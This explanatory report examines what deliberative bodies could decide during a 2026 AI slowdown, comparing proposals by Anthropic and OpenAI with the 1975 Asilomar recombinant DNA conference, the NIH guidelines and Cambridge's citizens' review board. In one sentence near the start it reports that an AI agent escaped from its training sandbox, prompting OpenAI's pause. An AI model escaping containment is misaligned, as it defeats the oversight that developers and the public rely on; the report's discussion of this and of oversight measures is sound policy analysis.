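# What deliberative bodies could decide during a technology slowdown

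## What an AI slowdown would leave to be decided, and by whom

A technology slowdown is a deliberate effort to develop a technology at a slower pace. It may include a moratorium, or pause, which temporarily halts one defined activity, but work can also continue more slowly without one. People who call for a slowdown often add that society should use the time to decide, with experts and the public, how to go on. In practice that means convening a deliberative body, a group that hears evidence, discusses it and reaches a joint conclusion on a public question. Since the 1970s governments and scientists have convened such bodies on genetic engineering, nuclear power, climate policy and dangerous viruses. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers of artificial intelligence, held back some of their own work and called for limits on everyone's, which raised the prospect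 of convening such bodies on AI.

### The slowdown in early December 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Frontier models are those at or near the highest capability reached so far. Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, that democratic governments and industry together govern the pace of development, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and pacing. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei would slow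 development by blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The outline is not binding, but Amodei announced two measures alongside it that bind Anthropic for as long as the company keeps to them. Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the aim was to improve alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its makers intend, and the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. More than 100 technical employees moved to safety-related work. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models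 more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

OpenAI had paused earlier and under more pressure, halting the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, the sealed environment where it was training. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that all frontier labs accept shared limits on how capable superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve, and a lab would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

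The suggested measure is perplexity. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Pre-training loss is the average of −ln *p* over a large body of text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word or fragment that came next, and perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so a lower perplexity means better predictions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed in November that each lab adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross a limit only once its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. This is also a proposal that no lab has to follow.

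The widest agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. The signatories agreed that frontier developers should have internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee all three. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, though the signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day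 of accelerating ambition*. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. Frontier developers' legal duties come from other sources, such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

### Four types of open question

Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be set, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. Amodei's outline is more detailed, but it also depends on decisions no one has made yet. These decisions fall into four types, and a body well suited to one may be badly suited to another.

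A **go/no-go question** is a choice between allowing and refusing one defined activity. The clearest example from the 2026 proposals is whether a particular lab may train a model past the first common limit. Altman and Brockman tie that limit to whether people can still monitor what models do, but they name nobody outside the labs to judge that. The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, since a published threshold would at least let outsiders see a lab cross it. Still, if the labs set the limit, move it and judge their own safeguards, they keep the decision, as they do now. Amodei would give it to the government, which could block both commercial releases and internal training through a defined administrative process. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project,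 which forecasts AI development, supports that power. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects contested judgment calls whoever holds it, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to prevent them.

**Rule-writing** means drafting the detailed conditions under which an activity may go ahead, including what counts as a sufficient safeguard. Even a short principle can require a lot of drafting. Under Amodei's proposed speed limit, no company could use a significantly more capable model to enhance the capabilities of later ones for an initial 60 to 90 days. Companies have for years used AI to speed up the arithmetic on their chips and to write code that filters data, as Amodei observes, and the drafters would have to specify whether those uses count as enhancements.

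Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, address a closely related problem, which is how to define the work covered by a cap on the computing power (compute) that companies may use to make AI more capable. Their definition has to slow progress substantially when the cap binds, hold up against companies that relabel their work, and be simple enough for reasonable experts to agree on most cases. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three conditions. Westover and Sheffield reject that option because companies could then not use their remaining compute for safety research, and because they want outsiders to keep some access to the models. Drafting the definition is expert work, but it depends throughout on a preference about which mistakes to tolerate. They would rather count some harmless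 work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI, and they would consider dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development if those prove hard to police.

**Value questions** are choices about aims, acceptable risk or who bears the cost, which facts alone do not settle. Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide one such question, how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. OpenAI has held a similar view since at least 2023, when it wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, and admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for that.

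Who bears the risk is a separate question. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei arguing that AI companies should pay for harms they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI law should not shield them from liability. Mowshowitz, a critic of Anthropic on much else, strongly agrees that liability must stay. But under a fault-based rule, victims bear the loss when the company did take reasonable care. Most legal systems accept that for ordinary accidents. Engineers are no better placed than anyone else to judge whether people would accept it for a catastrophe.

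**Technical findings** concern what a model can do and how fast the field is moving. In 2026 they were harder to establish than they might appear. In November the evaluation group METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. METR reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three figures for public use: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides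 its compute. The company plans to have embedded outsiders monitor these figures.

Perplexity, which is calculated from loss, also has problems. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks it is an excellent research tool, but *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore make a model far more useful, or more dangerous, at that stage without changing its measured loss.

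Real decisions usually combine several of these types. To decide whether a lab may cross a limit, a body needs a finding about the model, a rule about safeguards and some view of how much risk is tolerable. If it has only the first two, it will assume a tolerable level of risk without noticing.

### Three kinds of body and three tests

A citizens' assembly consists of ordinary people, chosen by lottery to mirror the population and briefed by experts. The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang have proposed one on the pace of AI. The case for a lottery is strongest on value questions, where experts have no special authority. An expert commission has members appointed for their knowledge or standing. Trump told reporters in September that the White House was considering a ten-person AI safety committee (Deutscher 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign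 voluntary White House AI safety accord*), which would be an expert commission if its members were chosen on that basis. In a multi-stakeholder forum, governments, companies, researchers and civic groups negotiate or draft together. The signatories of the voluntary White House accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, but their meetings would be at most a partial version of such a forum, since the participants are the companies that the standards would govern.

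Any of these can produce a thoughtful document, but a slowdown requires decisions that pass three tests. The decision must be binding, so that those it concerns have to follow it by law, by contract or as a condition of funding. It must be technically informed, meaning that the members had the relevant evidence and used it. The body must also reach it within twelve months of convening. Passing two of these tests is fairly common. A panel of specialists can be quick and well informed but have no power over anyone, and a legislature can bind everyone but take years to decide.

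The METR episode suggests that the second test will be harder to meet for AI than one would expect from the number of willing experts. A body that worked only from published material in November 2026 would have lacked most of the evidence that METR relied on. It would have needed a right of access to company records, or trusted evaluators who had that right.

### How a conclusion comes to bind

Deliberative bodies seldom have power of their own, so what they conclude has to acquire force from somewhere. There are five main routes.

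- **Power delegated in advance.** A legislature or government gives a body authority before it starts, and the decision takes effect when the body makes it. Amodei's speed limit would work partly in this way, because a qualified agency could lengthen the waiting period substantially without going back to Congress. This is the quickest route once it exists, but somebody has to pass the first law.
- **A law or ordinance passed afterwards.** The body advises and elected politicians enact, amend or ignore the advice. At the federal level in the United States this route was nearly closed in late 2026. It may open in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects a potentially chilly response from the White House. States can act sooner, unless a federal law forbids them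 to. Amodei wants any federal bill to be mainly a floor that states may exceed, and if Congress chose a ceiling instead, a state could no longer give binding force to stricter advice.
- **A funding condition.** Whoever pays for the work makes compliance a term of the money. This suits research that lives on public grants. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut in November, by Ortutay's account, so a grant-making agency has little hold on it, although a government can attach terms to what it buys.
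- **A referendum.** Voters decide, and the deliberative body frames the question or informs the vote. The United States has no national referendum, but many states hold ballots on proposed laws.
- **Promised adoption.** An office-holder publicly undertakes to follow the advice. This needs no legislation and can happen in an afternoon. It also has no legal force, and therefore fails the first test even when the office-holder keeps the promise.

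### Weeks or years

The delays Anthropic has announced are short compared with the time a deliberative body needs. Six weeks is about a ninth of the twelve months the third test allows. The delays are even shorter when measured by their effect. Lifland gave the AI Futures Project's estimates of the effect of each of Amodei's measures. The figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and those for the two waiting periods assume that companies maintain the waits throughout the period of rapid, AI-driven progress the group expects.

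| Measure | Length | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's postponed pre-training | At least 6 weeks, once | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days for each frontier model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| Amodei's proposed legal waiting period | 60–90 days for each frontier model | The same two milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

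The delay in the first row is small because Anthropic postponed a training run but continued its research. Lifland thinks the model's estimate of that delay is slightly too low. Even so, a body that met during those six weeks would be deliberating about a field that had advanced almost as far as it would have without the postponement.

Lifland and his colleagues want something much longer. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei regards stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes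 AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Much of the dispute is about how long the safety problem will take to solve. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help in the research, and concludes that many years of slowdown are necessary. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so on his view a domestic slowdown would have to end before the work is done. A long pause would give up a great deal for little benefit if Amodei is right about the science, but 90 days per model would be far too short if Lifland is right. Neither side wants to let China win a race. They disagree on whether an early American pause would make a deal more likely or just use up the lead, and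 nobody has tried one.

The two plans would place different demands on a deliberative body. Under Amodei's, questions would come up again with each new model, and the body would have two or three months each time unless the agency extended the wait. It would therefore need to exist beforehand, with its powers and access settled. The AI Futures Project's plan, a pause followed by a slowdown of years, would leave time for almost any procedure. But the project wants the pause to begin as soon as possible, so someone would have to make the largest go/no-go decision before deliberation started.

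## Asilomar and the American rules on recombinant DNA, 1974–1976

In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked scientists everywhere to put off a few kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA until an international meeting could discuss the dangers. They did on a small scale what the AI Futures Project now proposes for AI, which is to halt first and deliberate later. The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, and ended the pause. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued stricter rules that its grant-holders had to follow.

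### The hazard and the pause

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources, often from species that cannot interbreed. Bacterial enzymes cut the DNA at particular points and leave ends that stick to other ends cut in the same way. Scientists usually join the foreign piece to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry outside their chromosome, and put the result into a bacterium, which copies it every time it divides. Much of the worry arose because the usual bacterium was *Escherichia coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, including ones that cause disease. A gene for a toxin or antibiotic resistance, or one from a tumor virus, might therefore escape from the laboratory and spread.

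In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing one of the first worrying experiments. His laboratory planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into *E. coli*. The biologist Robert Pollack telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that part of his work. Two years later Herbert Boyer told a scientific conference about a much easier method of joining DNA, which he had developed with Stanley Cohen. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee on the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg.

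The committee did its main work in a single day, April 17, 1974, when seven scientists met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. None of the seven specialized in plasmids. Cohen, a plasmid specialist, feared that the committee would single out plasmid research and threatened to publish a separate letter. Berg then invited him to sign the committee's letter. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives the fullest account of what followed the meeting, and it is partly an insider's, since Donald Fredrickson directed NIH from 1975 to 1981.

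The letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), appeared in July with eleven signatures. It asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumor viruses, to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The signatories also urged caution in joining animal DNA to plasmids, asked NIH to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted they were acting on a potential risk that nobody had demonstrated.

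Nobody could enforce the request. Many scientists protested, but all observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The halt was narrow and a meeting to reconsider it was already expected, which probably helped. Some funders also backed it. Fredrickson notes that the French government's research agency imposed a similar moratorium through its grant reviews that summer.

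### What the meeting decided

The participants had to decide whether the pause should end and, if so, on what conditions. They decided that most of the work should resume, with stricter precautions where the estimated risk was higher. Physical containment used cabinets, filters, air pressure and careful technique to keep organisms in the laboratory. Biological containment relied on bacteria and carriers of DNA that were too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

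Biological containment greatly helped the meeting make progress. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, led a session on it on the second afternoon. That night, specialists in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, worked late and by morning had designed a safer phage on paper. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) predicted that such organisms would make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. It sets out four levels of containment, each adding to the one before.

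| Level | Main precautions | Example of an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | No eating, drinking or smoking; laboratory coats; prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth; entry for laboratory staff only; safety cabinets for work likely to produce aerosols | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
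| Moderate | Gloves; lower air pressure than outside; weakened bacteria and carriers | Putting random pieces of DNA from warm-blooded animals into bacteria |
| High | Air locks; showers on the way out; treatment of exhaust air and waste; rigorously tested bacteria and carriers | Extending the drug resistance of the more virulent human pathogens |

The participants thought a few experiments were too dangerous for any of these levels and wanted scientists to keep deferring them. These were copying DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, working with toxin genes, and growing cultures of more than ten liters that could make products harmful to people, animals or plants. Protection was to be strictest at the start, and the statement described the risk ratings as interim and recommended continual reassessment, with annual meetings.

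Within four days, the question had changed from whether to allow the experiments to what rules should govern them. The draft rules rested on guesses about which DNA was most dangerous. Mammalian DNA ranked high because it seemed more likely to carry hidden viruses that could infect people, but nobody had the data to say how much more likely. Fredrickson points out that the experiments people feared would eventually supply the answers. A complete and indefinite halt would have left the risks as uncertain as before.

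### Who came, and how they voted

*Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press. The organizers mostly invited people who were doing or considering recombinant DNA research, or who had special knowledge of its hazards. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal disease, thought that far too few participants had handled dangerous germs. When he asked the members of the plasmid panel to raise their hands if they had such experience, they sheepishly admitted that they had too little.

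The organizers kept human genetic engineering and biological weapons off the agenda. One working group nevertheless recommended a treaty banning military uses, according to Grace (2015), *The Asilomar Conference*, a study written for an AI safety institute. The public had no part in the proceedings. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent an open letter asking that the moratorium continue until the public had a way to take part. The organizers handed out copies, but the conference never formally discussed the letter.

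Outsiders did get a hearing on the third evening, when a panel of lawyers spoke. Roger Dworkin described how courts might hold the scientists liable for an accident and suggested that even the secretary of labor might write their rules. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) recounts that Alexander Capron told the scientists they were not competent to weigh the risks of their experiments against the benefits, because that was a social decision. Capron was right that the meeting faced a value question as well as a technical one, but by Fredrickson's account the scientists resolved to close ranks and show the world that they could finish what they had started.

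Berg and the other organizers stayed up that night writing a provisional statement. Everyone had a copy on the last morning, with a deadline of noon. When someone asked whether they would vote on each paragraph, Berg said he preferred to find consensus more informally. Brenner then forced a show of hands on whether work should go on with safeguards, and an overwhelming majority agreed that it should. Agreeing on the details was harder. People tried to change the definitions of hazard from the floor, and one man shouted that the organizers had "prostituted" his working group's statement.

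Berg called the final vote after the lunch bell had rung. Cohen protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording. Four or five people voted against it, including Cohen and the Nobel laureates Joshua Lederberg and James Watson. Watson had signed the 1974 letter. Support among the majority was weaker than the vote suggested. Anderson, for example, voted in favor but later explained that he had not had time to consider all the issues and so could not be completely negative. The participants left the final wording to the organizers, who revised it in light of the debate and written comments. The final version, published in June 1975, omitted a section that the conference had not discussed and that applied mainly to American institutions. In their report to the Academy, the organizers attached a separate outline of ways to monitor compliance.

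### Two decisions, two results

The meeting easily passes the time test. It lasted four days, and even counting the pause and the preparation, the decision came a little over ten months after the committee's session in April 1974.

The discussion at Asilomar was also technically informed, though unevenly. The participants knew more than anyone about joining DNA but much less about how infections spread. Anderson and a colleague presented evidence that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, and the plasmid panel's report included calculations on the same point. Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for the participants to consider this evidence fully, and that scientists dismissed the danger of K-12 becoming an epidemic germ only after another conference, at Falmouth in 1977.

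The meeting's proposals were not binding. In the published statement, the organizers urged scientists to use them "as a guide" until national bodies had drawn up their own codes. The day after the meeting, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met for the first time and proposed the Asilomar conclusions as interim rules for research that NIH supported. NIH accepted, but its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) concedes that scientists who disregarded the rules faced no sanctions, and predicts that the high level of voluntary compliance would decline over time.

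The guidelines of June 23, 1976, were binding from that day on NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). A committee at the researcher's institution had to review each project and could demand stricter precautions. NIH's reviewers then checked the proposed containment again. Under NIH's transition plan, scientists already holding grants would have to stop any part of their work that did not comply, but they could ask to keep using material they had made under the Asilomar rules.

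The NIH guidelines were also stricter than the Asilomar statement. The statement called for moderate containment when copying a piece of SV40 DNA that does not cause cancer, and would have allowed low containment once safer bacteria and carriers became available. NIH required one of its two highest containment levels for the same work, and it added to the list of forbidden experiments.

The guidelines did better than the meeting on technical knowledge, because the advisory committee had time to review its work. A subcommittee wrote a first draft, and the full committee revised it in July 1975. Many letters of criticism followed, most complaining that the rules were too lax. A new subcommittee wrote another version, and in December the committee compared all three versions line by line and voted on each item. Fredrickson then put the result before a second advisory group, which NIH had enlarged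 with people from law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environmental field. This group met in public in February 1976 and heard from outside witnesses. The advisory committee took up some of the objections in April, and Fredrickson made the final decision.

The process took almost 16 months from the committee's first meeting, so the guidelines fail the third test by about four months. The experts finished their proposal in just over nine months, which would have passed. Public comment and the director's decision took up the remaining time. NIH saved some time by issuing the guidelines before it had finished the environmental review that federal law normally required first. Fredrickson reasoned that dangerous organisms were more likely to escape while the weaker rules remained in place.

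NIH could enforce the rules without legislation because it decided which research to fund. The Congressional Research Service (1982) pointed out that the first version did not cover anyone NIH did not fund, though companies mostly followed the guidelines anyway, according to Grace. By 1978, members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to extend coverage to companies, but Congress was too divided to pass one, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines law on the advice of a board of residents.

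### Was it a good decision?

The feared organisms never appeared, and even in 1976 there were reasons to doubt that they would. A bacterium that carries useless foreign genes usually grows more slowly than its natural relatives, so they displace it. NIH worked through an example in which a modified strain starts as 90 percent of a population but grows 10 percent more slowly than the natural one. It falls to one in a million after about 200 generations, or eight to nine days if the bacteria divide every hour. The argument fails where the foreign gene helps the bacterium. Antibiotic resistance, one of the cases the 1974 letter had singled out, helps a bacterium in a patient taking antibiotics.

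Later experiments supported the reassuring view. In the best known, NIH scientists put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in mice, into *E. coli* K-12. Mice that swallowed the bacteria did not become infected. In December 1978 NIH issued looser guidelines, which *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports suggested shifting the burden of proof to those who wanted special precautions. Over the following years NIH exempted some types of experiment and left more of the reviewing to local institutions, according to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* says that laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe by 1982.

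Watson concluded that the whole episode had been a mistake and called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". Researchers did postpone worthwhile experiments and had to compete for a small number of secure laboratories. But a precaution against an unlikely disaster can be sensible even if the disaster never comes, and Fredrickson argues that later safety should not count as evidence in judging what people did in 1975. Fredrickson had issued the guidelines and so had a stake in that argument, but it is sound. A better criticism is that Anderson's evidence was already available at Asilomar, and participants might have given it more weight at a slower meeting with more specialists in infectious disease. Grace looked for strong evidence on whether the scientists should have known better and found none either way.

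It is also unclear whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. The weakened strains of *E. coli* were hardier than their designers believed. Grace imagines a dangerous organism that escapes about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of escape. The precautions would halve the harm if the organism caused only stomach aches, but if the first escape would destroy civilization, they would delay that by only about a month.

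Others have seen Asilomar mainly as an effort by scientists to keep control of their own work. There is good evidence for this. Fredrickson, who was sympathetic, calls the belief in scientific self-government the central theme of the controversy, and Grace lists the wish to avoid regulation among the influences on the meeting. That motive casts doubt on whether the same people would have closed down a large area of research on a moderate suspicion of danger, but it does not show that they were too lenient about the experiments they did consider, which proved safer than they had assumed. The rules became tighter after Asilomar, when critics outside the meeting could comment on the drafts.

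The decision's best feature was that NIH could change it. The seven-month pause produced working papers and a plan for safer bacteria, but little new evidence about the danger. Most of the evidence came after research resumed, and NIH loosened the rules as it accumulated. Resuming research under rules that can be revised works when an early mistake is survivable or, as happened here, when the first experiments turn out to be harmless.

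### Mirror life

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. This time the program included biological weapons and mirror bacteria, a hazard that most biologists had first heard of two months earlier. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but all known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars.

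In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working toward mirror cells, warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defenses of people, animals and plants. The viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them. The scientists said that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and that funders should refuse to support the attempt. Nobody could make mirror bacteria yet, and the scientists thought the ability was probably at least a decade away.

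The mirror-life call resembles the 1974 letter in that people in the field asked their colleagues to hold back because of a risk nobody had demonstrated. But Berg's committee was trying to stop experiments that laboratories could already do, and it needed a meeting within months. The mirror-life group made its call much earlier in the research, when it estimated there were years left to study the danger, and it set no end date for the halt.

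The group could answer the go/no-go question only for its own members. At further meetings in 2025, researchers turned to the harder problem of writing a rule for how far short of a living mirror cell the work should stop. Mirror-image proteins may make useful drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror-image ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would make them easier to produce but would also be a large step toward a mirror bacterium. Researchers who agreed that nobody should build the bacterium disagreed about the ribosome. Like Asilomar, their meetings could not bind anyone, so a funder or a government would still have to enforce any limit they agreed on.

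## The citizens' board on DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–1977

On June 23, 1976, the day NIH issued its guidelines on recombinant DNA, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on whether the guidelines would protect people living near a laboratory Harvard was planning. By the following February, a board of residents had examined the question, and the council had turned most of the board's advice into a law that applied to everyone in the city.

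### From a classified notice to a moratorium

Harvard planned to convert space in its biology building into a laboratory at P3, the second highest of NIH's four levels of physical containment. The university had to hold a public meeting about the construction, and in February 1976 it announced one in the classified pages of a local newspaper. According to Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), the notice mentioned research on animal cells, tumors, viruses and plasmids but not recombinant DNA, and few people came. But several Harvard biologists opposed the laboratory, and worried scientists invited city councillor Barbara Ackermann to a later meeting. In June a weekly paper put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci called for a public hearing.

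Vellucci had quarreled with Harvard for years and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard for parking. At the hearing he demanded a guarantee that the experiments carried no risk. Mark Ptashne, the molecular biologist behind the plan, could only answer that no recombinant DNA experiment had ever produced a known dangerous organism. Councillor David Clem asked what Ptashne would do if one did. *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (Distillations, 2025) includes recordings of the exchange and of Clem later explaining that he could not judge the scientific risk, so he looked at how NIH had arrived at its guidelines. Clem told Maxine Singer, a biochemist who presented the guidelines for NIH, that people with a vested interest in an activity should not also regulate it.

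Vellucci proposed banning all recombinant DNA work in the city for at least two years. Ptashne protested that this would stop virtually every experiment in Harvard's biochemistry department, including some that nobody had called dangerous. At a second hearing, on July 7, the council instead voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or the highest level, P4. It also called for a board to review the hazards. In Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), the activists who had sent an open letter to Asilomar objected that work at the lower levels would continue with almost no physical barriers, although nobody had measured whether it was safer.

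Robert Neer, who later chaired the city's biohazards committee, told Cambridge Day (2026) that it was noble of the scientists to pause voluntarily, but that residents took the pause as an admission of guilt.

### Who sat on the board

The City of Cambridge (1976) let its city manager, James Sullivan, choose the board's members, and he explained his choices in a letter to the council on August 6. Some people had urged him to seat supporters and opponents of the research alongside neutral citizens. He refused because he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted a panel of biologists and geneticists. But the city faced the problem only because scientists disagreed about the hazards, and Sullivan thought it would be extremely difficult to find knowledgeable scientists who had not already made up their minds. He chose residents from different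 parts of the city who had no stake in the research.

Recent accounts, including those of Distillations and Cambridge Day, give the board seven members. Sullivan's letter numbers nine appointees, and Cramer, in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*, listed them all at the time:

- Francis Comunale, the city's health commissioner, as chair
- Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor
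- Cornelia Wheeler, a former city councillor
- William LeMessurier, a structural engineer
- John Brusch, a physician certified in infectious disease
- Constance Hughes, a public health nurse and social worker
- Sister Mary Lucille Banach, secretary to the board of a hospital
- Mary Nicoloro, a member of a neighborhood citizens' committee
- Sheldon Krimsky, associate director of an urban and environmental policy program at Tufts University

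Comunale then gave up voting because of a possible conflict of interest, according to Park and Thacher's *Dealing With Experts* (1977). That left eight voting members, four women and four men, with Hayes as chair.

The board was not quite as neutral as Sullivan wanted, since Scheffler describes Krimsky, one of its members, as aligned with Science for the People, which was calling for a much wider halt. But the board did include Brusch, a specialist in infectious disease, and Ephraim Anderson had complained that Asilomar had far too few such specialists.

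### Four months of testimony

Sullivan gave the board two months to consider whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. Members were to review NIH's decision, its containment methods, how laboratories' compliance was checked, and the procedures for accidents such as fires. They could hire consultants and ask Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for laboratory plans and safety committee reports, but Sullivan's letter gave them no power to compel an answer.

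The board took more than four months. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that it heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours. Park and Thacher write that the board met "biweekly", which could mean every two weeks, but Distillations and Cambridge Day both report that it met twice a week. Twice a week is more likely, because about 35 three-hour meetings would account for the 100 hours, whereas fortnightly meetings would have had to last some 11 hours each.

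The members started with the NIH guidelines and a large file of material from both sides. In open and closed sessions they questioned NIH officials, prominent advocates of the research, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People. The biologist Phillip Sharp hosted them at MIT and explained what its researchers planned to do, according to Vijee Journalist's *From Controversy to Cure*. The board worked like a jury, and Scheffler reports that it wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city. Evidence could meet this demanding standard, but could not provide the absolute guarantee Vellucci wanted.

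Lay members could question the basis for a scientist's claim even though they could not check the experiments. Krimsky, whose comments Park and Thacher printed, wrote that scientists often supported their assurances with assumptions, analogies and extravagant extrapolation from a small amount of data. Some members doubted that results obtained under ideal conditions would hold in a working laboratory, a doubt that requires no training in molecular biology. Disagreement among the witnesses also helped. Park and Thacher attribute much of the board's critical approach to local scientists and technicians who were willing to contradict Harvard, MIT and NIH. A city without two research universities might have struggled to find such people.

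The moratorium was due to expire in early October, when the board was about halfway through its work, and the council extended it by three months. The extension delayed little research because hardly any researchers had a laboratory ready. MIT's P3 rooms were available from late December, and The Harvard Crimson reported that Harvard's would not be finished until June.

### From advice to ordinance

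On December 21 the board reported to the health commissioner. Its members agreed unanimously that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additions:

- Each institution would write a manual of its procedures and train all laboratory staff in safety.
- The safety committee that NIH already required at each institution would include people from several disciplines, a representative of the technicians, and at least one member of the community with no ties to the institution.
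- All P3 experiments would use weakened *E. coli* of at least the grade NIH called EK2.
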